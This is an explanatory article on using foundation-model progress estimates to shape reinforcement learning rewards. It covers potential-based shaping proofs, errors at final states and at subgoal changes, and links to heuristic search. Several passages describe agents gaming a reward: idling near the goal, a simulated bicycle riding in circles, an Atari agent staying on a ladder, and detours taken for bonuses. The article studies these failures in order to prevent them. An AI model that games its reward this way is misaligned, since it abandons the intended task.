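# Guiding a Reinforcement Learning Agent with a Foundation Model's Progress Estimates: Effects on the Agent's Goal and on Learning Speed

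## How a model's progress estimate reaches a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. It works best when reward comes often, but in many tasks reward comes only once, at the end, and only if the agent succeeds. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to provide more frequent reward using foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on text or on text and images. Given a scene, such a model can output a progress estimate, which is a number, usually from 0 to 1, that indicates how close the task is to completion. Rewarding an agent for progress may teach it faster, but it may also teach it something other than the task. Both effects depend largely on how the estimate is used in the reward.

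### The agent and its task

The Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, a standard practice task, is a small example of reinforcement learning. The agent moves around a grid and must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green goal square. A state is a full description of one moment: where the agent is and which way it faces, where the key is, and whether the door is locked. The actions are turning left or right, stepping forward, picking up an object and operating the door, plus two that have no effect in this task. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means changing that rule.

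The task reward defines the intended goal. In Door Key, an attempt, or episode, ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. A failure earns 0 and a success earns up to 1, with a deduction for every step the agent took. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose instead that success always earns exactly 1 and that later rewards are reduced by a discount γ, a number below 1. The first step's reward counts in full, the second's is multiplied by γ, the third's by γ², and so on. The sum of these discounted rewards over an episode is the return. With γ = 0.9, reaching the goal on the tenth step gives a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and reaching it on the twentieth gives about 0.14, so the agent gets a higher return by reaching the goal sooner.

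The optimal value of a state, written V*, is the highest expected return an agent can get from that state. One step from the goal it is 1, and ten steps away it is 0.39. An agent that had V* for every state could pick each action by looking only one step ahead. Most of the work in reinforcement learning is finding V*, or a policy as good as the one it implies, from experience alone.

When the reward arrives only at the end, the agent's early experience gives it almost nothing to learn from. An untrained agent acts at random, and almost every episode returns 0, whether the agent reached the locked door with the key or spun in a corner. Müller and Kudenko (2026) point out in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that such returns cannot direct the search until the agent has reached the goal once by chance. If a task takes ten particular actions in a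 row, and the agent picks each at random from five, it succeeds about once in 9.8 million attempts. Most tasks allow detours, so the true odds are better, but they still shrink fast as the task gets longer. Wiewiora (2003) notes in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that if the agent's initial value estimates are too low, the time to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

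After its first success, the agent has to work out which of its actions led to the reward, a problem called credit assignment. Picking up the key helped and the aimless turning beforehand did not, but the only reward comes after both. This problem also gets worse as tasks get longer. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) cites results in which the experience needed grows at least as fast as the square of the number of steps that matter. Its example of a long task is OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2 in episodes of about 20,000 steps. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) reports that the program used 180 years of play for each day of training.

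### Asking the model

A foundation model has learned a good deal about keys and doors before the agent starts learning. To use this knowledge, the training program sends the model a picture or text description of the scene, the goal in words, and a question such as "how close is the agent to finishing, from 0 to 1?" In Door Key, plausible answers would be 0.1 at the start, 0.4 once the agent has the key, 0.7 once the door is open, and 0.9 one step from the goal.

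The wording of the question put to the model varies a lot between systems. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods for robots, describes one called TOPReward that asks the model whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the score. Another, RoboReward, first trains the model further on robot recordings so that it gives structured scores. Some systems show the model the scene before and after an action and ask how much has changed. Müller and Kudenko show the model two pictures and ask which is nearer the goal. They then train a small network on many such answers to give any single picture a score between 0 and 0.9.

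A single image may not be enough for the model to estimate progress. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that must move several objects. Picking up the second object looks almost the same as picking up the first, though the job is further along. Training can also run to millions of steps, and querying a large model at each one is slow and expensive. Müller and Kudenko therefore use small models and accept less accurate answers.

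### Four uses of the answer

The simplest approach is to use the estimate directly as the reward. An agent that enters a state the model scores at 0.4 receives a reward of 0.4, and receives it again on the next step if nothing has changed. RL-VLM-F, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, works this way. A vision-language model compares pairs of images, a network turns the comparisons into a score, and the score is the reward. Müller and Kudenko built their own system by modifying RL-VLM-F because they saw a risk in relying on a reward that is only as good as the model's judgments.

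In their version the task reward stays, and the agent receives on top of it only the change in score. Write Φ(s) for the number assigned to state s, called its potential. Each step then earns the task reward plus

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a step that raises the score from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.06 to the agent's reward, and the step back subtracts 0.13. This method is called potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that it does not change which policies are best.

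A model can also write the reward as a program, which then runs without the model. For Door Key, the program might return 0.3 when the agent holds the key, another 0.3 when the door is open, and the rest depending on the agent's distance from the goal. Text2Reward turns a task description into such code, and a later system, Eureka, has the model revise its code based on training results. People can read and correct the program, and running it takes almost no compute. But the program needs access to the facts it uses, such as whether the door is open. A simulator can provide these, but a robot's camera gives only pixels. Zhang and colleagues add that the code can run as written and still miss the intended behaviour. The term "generated reward" covers both programs that a model writes and scores that it gives directly.

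The remaining use changes the discount along with the reward. Cheng and colleagues start from a heuristic, which in their work means any prior guess h(s) of the optimal value, and a mixing number λ between 0 and 1. Each step earns

task reward + (1 − λ)γh(next state),

and the learner works with the discount λγ in place of γ. At γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5 the new discount is 0.45. A reward five steps further on then counts for about 0.02 where it used to count for 0.59. The agent in effect plans a few steps ahead and leaves everything beyond to the guess, which makes the problem much smaller. At λ = 1 the original problem returns. Cheng and colleagues raise λ during training, so that a poor guess loses its hold as experience accumulates.

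Until then, a poor guess does damage, as a toy example shows. An agent starts in the third of ten cells in a row, and the best policy is to walk right all the way, through a penalty. With λ = 0.5, the learner settles on a worse policy when the guess is the values of a short-sighted policy, but finds the best one when the guess is the values of a purely random policy. The random policy earns less from the starting cell than the short-sighted one, but it provides a good enough guess because its values follow the same trend along the row as the optimal values.

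Cheng and colleagues took their guesses of the optimal value from recorded data and engineered knowledge. A progress estimate can replace these guesses in the formula, but it measures something slightly different. For example, halfway along a twenty-step route, the progress is 0.5, while the optimal value at γ = 0.9 is 0.39.

### Standing still for reward

Handing out the raw score can go wrong even when every score is right. Take the agent one step from the goal, in the state that the model correctly scores at 0.9. If it finishes, it receives 1 and the episode ends. If it stays, by pressing one of the buttons without effect, it receives 0.9, then 0.9 again, and so on. With γ = 0.9 and no time limit the return from staying is

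0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9² + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.

So the best policy under this reward never enters the goal square. A time limit hardly helps, since waiting for two steps already earns 1.71. By the same formula, waiting forever beats finishing at once even in a low-scoring state, as long as the score is above 0.1. The designer could raise the prize for finishing above 9, but that threshold depends on the discount, and at γ = 0.99 it rises to 90.

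The same choice comes out differently under the other formulas, if the score counts as 0 once the episode is over.

| What the agent receives | Return from waiting forever at 0.9 | Return from finishing now |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 1 |
| Raw score at every step, 1 for finishing | 9 | 1 |
| Task reward plus difference of scores | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| Score as a guess of value, λ = 0.5 | 0.74 | 1 |

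When the reward is based on differences in the score, each idle step reduces the agent's total reward by 0.09, and finishing still yields exactly 1 more than waiting, as it did under the task reward alone. The table has no row for generated code because its effect depends on what the model writes. For example, a program that gives a reward of 0.3 at every step for holding the key has the same fault as the raw score.

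A progress estimate resembles a value, which is a forecast of future reward, but the agent collects it as if that reward had already arrived. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that even a little of this confusion can lead to the worst possible behavior. Its example is an endless loop of three states: a waiting state with no reward, a halfway state with a reward of −1 per step, and a goal state that gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to wait. The agent leaves the waiting state with only a small probability ε at each step. Suppose M is 100, ε is 0.01, and the designer changes the halfway reward to 5 to encourage progress. Staying in the halfway state forever now averages 5 per step, while going round the loop averages about 1. By the true reward, staying averages −1, the worst possible result. For any fixed share of value mixed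 into the reward, however small, the agent ends up with this true average of −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough.

The proof covers only that small example, but Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from human judgments. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must cross a ladder to fetch a key, the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

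The best-known case is twenty years older. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent "drove in circles with a radius of 20 ..." (quoted in Klassen, 2016, in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions in which every step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If each step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back give a total reward of 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this pair enough times collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal. If the step back also loses the bonus of 3, the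 pair totals −2, the same as without the bonus.

### Two questions

The bicycle agent learned a behaviour that the reward favoured. Any use of a progress estimate therefore raises the question of which behaviour is best under the changed reward, and whether it is still the one the designer intended. Another question is how much experience the agent needs to find that behaviour.

The effect on the agent's goal is a poor guide to the effect on learning speed, and vice versa. Suppose a model replies 0.5 to every query and the agent is rewarded with the differences between successive replies. The best behaviour is still to fetch the key and open the door, but the agent has learned nothing about where the key is. If accurate scores are used directly as rewards, the agent may quickly reach the last square before the goal and stay there. Cheng and colleagues state that shaping with differences need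 not speed learning, because the agent must still explore to work out the long-term consequences of its actions.

The literature disagrees on how much bad estimates harm learning. Müller and Kudenko write that under potential-based shaping, less accurate answers from the model only reduce the gain in learning speed. But Wiewiora warns that a badly chosen potential has the same effect as bad initial guesses of value, which can lead to poor learning.

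For both questions, some of the evidence is mathematical and comes from reinforcement learning and from heuristic search, an older field that studies how estimates of remaining distance can guide a search for a route. The rest consists of experiments that measure how accurate the models' estimates are, compare training runs with and without guidance, and test what a policy does after long optimization against a model's score.

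## Proofs about the goal: when wrong estimates leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem on potential-based shaping holds for any numbers Φ assigns to the states, so a model can score a dead end at 0.9 and an open door at 0.1 without changing the agent's best policy. However, the proof makes assumptions about how the training program computes the scores, and a program built around a language model can break them without anyone noticing.

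### Why the added terms cancel

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Shaping then adds

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

to its return. Entering s₁ contributes γΦ(s₁), and leaving s₁ takes the same amount away. The same happens at every later state, so almost everything cancels. After N steps the added terms sum to

γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(s₀).

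If the episode never ends and the scores are bounded, the first term goes to zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). If the episode ends, the first term is zero only when the last state has potential zero.

The table shows the calculation for a three-step episode at γ = 0.9. One model gives the three states before the end sensible scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, while another gives them wrong scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. The final state counts as 0 in both cases.

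| Discounted amount that shaping adds | Sensible scores | Confused scores |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.260 | 0.710 |
| Second step | 0.207 | −0.648 |
| Third step | −0.567 | −0.162 |
| Total | −0.100 | −0.100 |

The confused scores inflate the reward for the first step, and the next two steps cancel the excess. The added rewards sum to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, and the agent does not choose that state. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, and a policy that beat another by 0.2 under the task reward still beats it by 0.2. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal for the same reason, so a policy that falls 0.05 short of the best under the shaped reward also falls 0.05 short under the task reward.

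Klassen presents the proof using the Bellman equation, which sets Q*(s, a), the highest expected return after taking action a in state s, equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for the task reward and rearranging gives the equation for the shaped reward, whose solution is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). This version of the proof covers every state the agent might be in, as well as the start. Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a given state, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

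Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the result also holds for learners that earn a bonus for keeping their actions varied. Conversely, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a change of reward is potential-based shaping if it shifts the return of every possible path from a given state by the same constant.

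### Why no other bonus is safe everywhere

Ng, Harada and Russell also called their form necessary, in a limited sense. According to the lecture notes *4 Inverse RL*, for any bonus that is not a difference of potentials, there is at least one environment and task reward for which no policy that is best under the changed reward is best under the original one.

Parr (2024) explains this in the lecture slides *Shaping* by considering loops of states, leaving discounting aside. If the bonuses around some loop add up to more than zero, an agent can keep gaining reward by repeating it forever, as the bicycle agent did. If they add up to zero around every loop, each state can be given a height, Φ, like a point on a hillside, and the bonus for each move is the change in height.

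Systems that use a model to estimate the change between the scenes before and after an action can fail this test. Suppose the model outputs +0.2 when a gripper moves towards a mug and −0.1 when it moves back. The agent then earns 0.1 for each round trip without making progress. A program that scores each scene separately and subtracts the scores avoids this problem, even if every score is wrong.

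*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that, in an environment with fixed dynamics, a bonus preserves the best policies for every possible task reward exactly when all policies are equally good under the bonus alone. This condition is necessary because all policies tie when the task reward is zero everywhere, so they must still tie once the bonus is added. Differences of potentials therefore give no goal to an agent that has no task reward.

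A designer with one particular task has more freedom. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward for that task may change in any way that leaves the same actions best in each state. In Door Key, for example, a larger reward for reaching the goal would leave the best actions unchanged, even though the increase is not a difference of potentials. But to make full use of this freedom, the designer would already have to know the best actions, which the training is meant to find. Far fewer changes preserve the whole ranking of policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) lists them: potential-based shaping, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and moving reward between the chance outcomes of an action without changing its average.

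### A language model's scores as potentials

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) applies the theorem to a system in which a language model plans and a reinforcement learning agent acts. The model splits an instruction into subgoals, such as "pick up the key". In response to a separate prompt, it rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal g. The potential Φ(s, g) is that rating times a constant c.

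Hounwanou and colleagues state in their proposition that, for any bounded Φ, every policy that is best under the shaped reward is also best for the original task, with any subgoal schedule that depends only on the state and the current subgoal. The model can therefore be "arbitrarily wrong" about individual states without changing the best policy. They contrast this with Text2Reward and Eureka, where a mistake in the generated reward program can change which policy is best. They recommend that anyone who shapes rewards with a language model either use potentials or explain why not.

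To check the proposition, they built a problem with three states. Moving forward takes the agent from the first state to the second, then to the third, where the episode ends with a reward of 1. The only other action gives a reward of −0.1 and puts the agent back in the first state. With γ = 0.9, going straight to the end has a return of 0.9. They compared all four fixed policies under four potentials: 0 everywhere, 1 everywhere, one with reversed signs, and an adversarial one with values 10 to 20 times the size of the reward. Going straight to the end was the best policy under all four.

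One result does not fit the theorem. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the best return should fall by Φ(s₀) = 1, from 0.9 to −0.1, but the reported figure is 0.71. The difference of 0.81 is γ² × 1, the discounted potential of the final state after two steps, which the program had left in the sum.

### Final states

In that test the leftover did no harm because it only made finishing more attractive. A different potential could have reversed the result. The table gives each behaviour's return in the three-state problem with no potential, with the potential of 1 that Hounwanou and colleagues used, and with a potential of −2 on the final state and 0 on the others.

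| Behaviour from the first state | Task reward only | Potential 1 everywhere | Final potential −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the end | 0.90 | 0.71 | −0.72 |
| Step forward and back forever | −0.47 | −1.47 | −0.47 |
| Never leave the first state | −1.00 | −2.00 | −1.00 |

In the last column, reaching the goal is worth 0.9 − 1.62 = −0.72, so the agent does better by stepping back and forth. Any final potential below about −1.7 has this effect. The proposition allows such a potential, because −2 is bounded, and a check on four examples could easily miss it.

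The theorem is correct, but it applies to a process that never ends. An agent that finishes stays in the final state forever, and shaping adds (γ − 1)Φ(final state) at every step it spends there. With a potential of −2, that is 0.2 per step. The discounted sum is 2 on reaching the final state, or 1.62 when discounted back to the start, which brings the return back to 0.9. A real training program ends the episode at the final state, so the agent never receives these rewards.

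*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) identified the problem and fixed it by setting Φ to zero in whatever state the episode stops. In its example, the correct ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the wrong ending has no reward and a potential of 1,000. At γ = 0.9, the last step earns 109 if it leads to the correct ending and 900 if it leads to the wrong one. The wrong ending earns more for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

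Progress estimates stay between 0 and 1, but a similar error can still occur if the wrong ending is closer. Suppose a robot must put a mug on the top shelf, and the episode ends as soon as it lets go of the mug. The top shelf is 20 steps away and a lower shelf is 5 steps away. The model scores a mug on the lower shelf at 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the robot gets 0.9¹⁹ from the task reward for using the top shelf, plus at most 0.9²⁰ from the final progress score, for a total of at most about 0.26. It gets 0.9⁵ × 0.8, or about 0.47, for using the lower shelf, even though it has not done the task. If the final potentials are set to zero, it gets 0.14 for the top shelf and nothing for the lower one.

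Time limits need the same treatment, because the state in which time runs out is a final state. Suppose one step remains, the model scores the current state at 0.9, and an attempt to finish succeeds three times in ten. A failed attempt leaves the agent in a state that the model scores at 0.1. Under the task reward, trying is worth 0.3 and waiting is worth nothing. But if final scores count, waiting earns 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and trying earns about 0.63, even when the model scores success at 1.

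Grześ had earlier proposed a simpler fix, giving no shaping reward on the last step. This only moves the error back one state, because the sum then ends with the potential of the state before the terminal one. Later definitions of shaping include the correct rule. Skalse and colleagues define a potential as zero in terminal states, and *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) imposes the same restriction for finite-length episodes.

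### Subgoals that change during an episode

The system that Hounwanou and colleagues describe has another gap, at the moments when the agent moves from one subgoal to the next. Their algorithm computes the shaping reward before it checks whether the agent has completed the subgoal. Both ends of the step therefore get a score against the old subgoal g:

γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g).

If the subgoal then changes to g′, the next step begins by subtracting Φ(s′, g′). The amount that came in at s′ and the amount that goes out no longer match, and the sum keeps a remainder of

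γ[Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s′, g′)],

multiplied by γᵗ if the step began at time t. The proof in the paper treats the whole sum as telescoping, which holds only while the subgoal stays the same.

The remainder is usually a bonus, because the agent has just completed the old subgoal, whose score is therefore near 1, and has hardly begun the new one. The bonus does no harm if every policy collects the same amount. But an agent can often choose which subgoals to complete, and the plan may include some that the task does not need.

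Suppose the goal is five steps away, and the plan starts with picking up a box that has no use. Fetching the box takes five steps, and the agent then reaches the goal on the tenth. At γ = 0.9 the direct route returns 0.66 and the detour 0.39. If the score falls from 1 to 0.1 when the subgoal changes, the detour also collects 0.9⁵ × 0.9 = 0.53. Its total of 0.92 makes it the better route. (Both figures leave out the starting score, which is the same for both routes.)

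Plans with useless steps are common, at least from a small model. Hounwanou and colleagues asked Qwen-2.5, an open language model with 14 billion parameters, for plans on 20 grid tasks and compared them with human-written plans. The model's plans averaged 8 subgoals, compared with about 3.6 in the human plans. They covered 55% of the human subgoals and included an average of 5.3 subgoals that matched no human subgoal.

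The algorithm replans every H steps, which makes the problem worse because the agent no longer runs out of subgoals. Suppose H = 10, γ = 0.99, and the planner alternates between subgoals at opposite ends of a room. An agent that gets close to each subgoal just before the plan changes, so that the score drops by 0.8 every time, collects about 7.6 in discounted reward over an endless episode, whereas completing the task earns at most 1.

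The correction is to treat the state and the subgoal together as the state, and to use the new subgoal at the new end of the step:

γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g).

These terms again cancel to −Φ(s₀, g₀). The program must check for completion and do any replanning before it calculates the reward. The corrected formula leaves the agent's goal unchanged, but it penalizes the agent at an important moment, when it completes a subgoal. If the score drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the agent loses 0.81 on that step.

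A potential that counts completed subgoals avoids this. Ng, Harada and Russell used one in a grid where the agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach the goal. As Klassen describes it, the potential was −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t, where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. This potential rises with every flag collected. A language-model version could add the score for the current subgoal to the number of subgoals already completed and divide by the length of the plan. With four subgoals, finishing the first would raise the potential from 0.225 to 0.275.

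### Scores that change

The original theorem assumes that a state's potential never changes. Training programs often violate this, for example by retraining the network that produces the scores as new pictures come in. Some researchers thought that an agent could not settle on a policy until its potential had settled. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise. Their shaping term is

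γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. Each score enters the sum on arrival and leaves it on departure as the same number, so the cancellation works as before. They also demonstrated the result with random potentials that never stabilised.

This holds only if the program keeps the score it used when the agent arrived at s. If it recomputes the score when the agent leaves, and the network has changed since arrival, the difference between the old and new scores stays in the return. For example, if the score rises from 0.4 to 0.5 between arrival and departure, a discounted −0.1 remains. These errors can keep occurring until the program stops retraining the network.

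The same reasoning applies to a language model that gives different answers to the same question. Hounwanou and colleagues estimate that their algorithm makes about two model calls per step, one for the state at the start of the step and one for the state at the end. Each state the agent passes through is therefore scored twice, once on arrival and once on departure. If the scores vary at random around the same average, the differences between them average out to zero. The ranking of policies by expected return then stays the same, and the agent only has a noisier signal to learn from. If the two scores differ systematically, perhaps because the prompt shows the state first in one query and second in the other, the differences accumulate.

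Querying the model once per visit and storing the answer removes both problems and halves the number of calls. The stored numbers then cancel whatever their values, even if the model's answers depend on the history of the episode or on chance. Only the first number remains, and the program stored it before the agent acted.

Devlin and Kudenko also state that the γ in the shaping term must equal the learner's discount. Parr mentions that practitioners sometimes leave it out. If the learner discounts at 0.9, leaving γ out amounts to correct shaping plus a tenth of the raw score at every step, which brings back some of the incentive to stand still. For example, if a designer doubles the scores before using them, a state one step from the goal might have potential 1.8. Without γ, waiting there returns 0 and finishing returns 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so the agent should wait. With γ, waiting forever returns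 −1.8, and finishing is better by exactly 1.

### Advice about actions

A model can also rate actions, for instance giving "turn left" 0.8 and "step forward" 0.1. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended shaping to potentials that depend on the action as well as the state, Φ(s, a). After the other shaping terms cancel, −Φ(s, a) remains, so shaping lowers each action's value by its rating. The agent must add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions.

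In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any reward-like advice into a potential, Φ. The program learns Φ during training as the long-run value of the advice with its sign reversed. They argued that if Φ starts at zero, the agent need not add anything back to its action values. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this is wrong, because each action's value is missing the current Φ(s, a), which moves away from zero during training.

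The error is serious because it leaves the advice in the reward. Once Φ has converged, it satisfies Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′), so the shaping term γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice. An agent that adds nothing back therefore learns from the task reward plus the raw advice, with no guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a grid of four squares, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method did not converge to the shortest route, and more exploration did not help. Agents that added the current Φ back found the shortest route. But when the advice was good, these corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice. The Φ that an agent adds back is more recent than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, and when the advice is helpful, this mismatch biases the agent against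 the recommended actions.

Behboudian and colleagues' own remedy, policy invariant explicit shaping, does not change the reward. The agent learns the value of each action from the task reward, and separately learns the long-run value of the advice. When choosing an action, it adds the two, with a weight on the advice that falls steadily from 1 to 0 over a set number of episodes, so the advice cannot affect the final policy. The method found the best policy on the small grid with bad advice, and sped up learning with good advice on a 20 × 20 grid and a pole-balancing task. However, the designer has to choose how fast the weight falls, and the researchers chose it knowing how good the advice was. On the small grid, they used 5 episodes for the bad advice and 50 for the good.

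Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, keep the bonus throughout training and correct it only where it would change the ranking of actions. The agent keeps separate estimates of future task reward and of future bonus. Let Q be the task return expected after the action, and V the task return expected from following the current policy. Let B(s) be the bonus expected from state s onwards, and F the bonus for this step. The method computes

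Ω = V − Q + B(s) − γB(s′) − F,

which is the correction that would make the action exactly as good as the current policy, counting task reward and bonus together. If the action is worse than the policy for the task (Q < V), the method adds Ω minus a tiny constant, but only when that is negative. Otherwise it adds Ω, but only when that is positive. For example, let V = 0.5, Q = 0.4, B(s) = 1, γB(s′) = 0.9 and F = 0.4. The action is worse for the task, but the bonus raises its total to 1.7 against 1.5 for the policy. Ω is −0.2, and the correction brings the total to just under 1.5.

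The corrected bonus can still favour some actions over others in the long run, which a difference of potentials cannot do. This is consistent with the necessity result, because the correction uses estimates of what is good in the particular task. Relying on these estimates also weakens the guarantee in practice. The proof assumes accurate values and a learner that settles only on policies that no small change would improve. Early in training the estimates are poor, and if the agent underrates a good action, the correction will cut the bonus for that action.

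Forbes and colleagues tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens rather than for progress. One earlier method lets the agent collect bonuses during the episode, then subtracts them all on the last step, scaled up to undo the discounting. In a 1,000-step episode at γ = 0.99, this scaling multiplies the subtracted amount by about 23,000. Agents trained this way never scored a point. Agents trained with Behboudian and colleagues' remedy did well at first, but got worse as the weight on the bonus approached zero and did not recover. The new method ended with higher scores than all the earlier policy-preserving methods. A version that phases in the correction also beat the uncorrected bonus.

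### Where training stops

The theorem compares policies by their return and does not establish which policy an agent will have when training ends. The added terms cancel over a whole episode, but the agent receives them one at a time. In the three-step example, the confused scores add a reward of 0.71 for the first step, which makes an agent that has not yet learned what follows more likely to repeat that step. Hounwanou and colleagues acknowledge that a bad potential can slow learning without limit and can steer exploration away from the useful parts of the environment. If training stops before the agent learns about the later penalties, its policy may never reach the goal, even though the best policy under its reward does.

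Their training experiment does not test any of this, because they ran it with shaping switched off (c = 0). They did so because scoring every step with a 14-billion-parameter model on an ordinary processor would have taken weeks. They trained agents on a 6 × 6 version of Door Key for 30,000 steps, with three runs per setting. Agents using PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with no language model succeeded in 28.1% of episodes. Agents that also received the model's current subgoal as text succeeded in 9.3%. The uncertainty ranges overlap (4.8% to 65.2% without the language model, 0% to 14.3% with it), and a single good run accounts for much of the first group's lead.

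The subgoals didn't help the second group, because the program that checked for completion looked for phrases such as "pick up" or "unlock the door", while the model had written instructions like "Turn left to face east again". The program registered no completed subgoals in any of the three runs, so the agents never got past the first one in their plans. Both groups had the same reward, and therefore the same best policy, but neither came near it. PPO typically needs about 500,000 steps to learn this task.

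## What heuristic search proves about admissible and consistent estimates

A program that plans a route, like an agent whose training ends early, usually has to stop before it has examined every possibility, and a misleading estimate can make it stop at the wrong answer. Since the 1960s, researchers in heuristic search have worked out which estimates prevent this. Their setting is simpler than reinforcement learning because actions have no random effects and the program knows in advance what each action does and what it costs.

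### How A* searches

The standard method is A* (pronounced "A-star"), from *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968). For every state s that it reaches, the program keeps two numbers. One is g(s), the cost of the cheapest path it has found so far from the start to s. The other is the heuristic h(s), an estimate of the cost still to come between s and the goal. Their sum estimates the cost of a whole route through s. A state is open if the program has reached it but not yet examined it. A* repeats these steps:

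1. Take the open state with the lowest g + h.
2. If it is a goal, stop and return the path that led there.
3. Otherwise close the state and expand it, which means listing every state that one action leads to, with its g.
4. If this turns up a cheaper path to a closed state, open that state again.

Hart and colleagues use the example of roads between cities, with the straight-line distance to the destination as h. If h is 0 everywhere, the program works like the older Dijkstra's algorithm, expanding cities in all directions in order of their distance from the start. The straight-line distance steers the program away from cities on the wrong side of the start. Better estimates narrow the search further, and Goldberg and Harrelson (2003), in *Computing the Shortest Path*, derived theirs from stored distances to a few landmarks. On a road map with 3 million junctions, their program typically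 found a route of 1,000 junctions after examining about 10,000.

### Admissible and consistent heuristics

A heuristic is admissible if its estimate h(s) is never more than the true remaining cost from s. Straight-line distance is admissible for road routes, since no road is shorter than a straight line. Hart and colleagues proved that A* with an admissible heuristic always returns a lowest-cost route.

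Suppose the shortest route to the goal has length 10 and h never overestimates. Until A* stops, some state on that route is open with the correct g, so its g + h is at most 10. A path of length 12 to the goal has a sum of 12. A* expands the state with the lowest sum first, so it continues along the shorter route before it accepts the longer one. If h instead overestimates by at most 3, the same argument shows that the open state's sum is at most 13, so A* returns a route of length at most 13.

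A heuristic is consistent if, for every step from s to s′ with cost c(s, s′),

h(s) ≤ c(s, s′) + h(s′).

Consistency means that a step can lower the estimate by at most the step's cost. A consistent heuristic that is 0 at the goal is also admissible. Along any route to the goal, the estimate must fall from h(s) to 0, and each step can lower it by at most that step's cost, so h(s) is at most the total cost of the route. Consistency also guarantees that A* has found the cheapest path to a state by the time it closes that state, so it never has to reopen one and step 4 is unnecessary. Hart and colleagues also proved that, apart from ties, no method with the same information and the same guarantee expands fewer states.

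With an admissible but inconsistent heuristic, A* still returns an optimal path, but it may expand the same states many times. *Exponential-Binary State-Space Search* (2019) cites examples that Martelli constructed in 1977, in which these repeated expansions make A* exponentially slower than a search with no heuristic. *Iterative Budgeted Exponential Search* (2019) proves that for every deterministic search method there is a problem with an admissible heuristic on which the method does exponentially more work than A* would with a consistent version of that heuristic.

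Reopening is less of a problem when every action counts as one step. A state reopens only when the program finds a path to it that is at least one step shorter. With N states, each can therefore reopen fewer than N times, so there are fewer than N² reopenings in total.

### Reduced costs and shaped rewards

The study of shortest paths has its own version of potential-based shaping. Goldberg and Harrelson assign a number to every state and adjust the cost of each step by the difference between the numbers at its two ends. If the numbers are the heuristic values, the adjusted or "reduced" cost is

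c(s, s′) + h(s′) − h(s).

As in shaping, the added terms cancel along the way, so the shortest path from the start to the goal stays the shortest.

To translate this into rewards, let each step earn −c(s, s′), set the potential Φ to −h, and leave out discounting. The shaped reward is then

−c(s, s′) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = −[c(s, s′) + h(s′) − h(s)],

or minus the reduced cost. A heuristic is consistent exactly when no reduced cost is negative, so under a consistent heuristic no step ever earns a positive shaped reward. If the heuristic is perfect, each step along a cheapest route earns 0 and any other step earns less than 0. An agent could then find its way by looking at the next reward alone.

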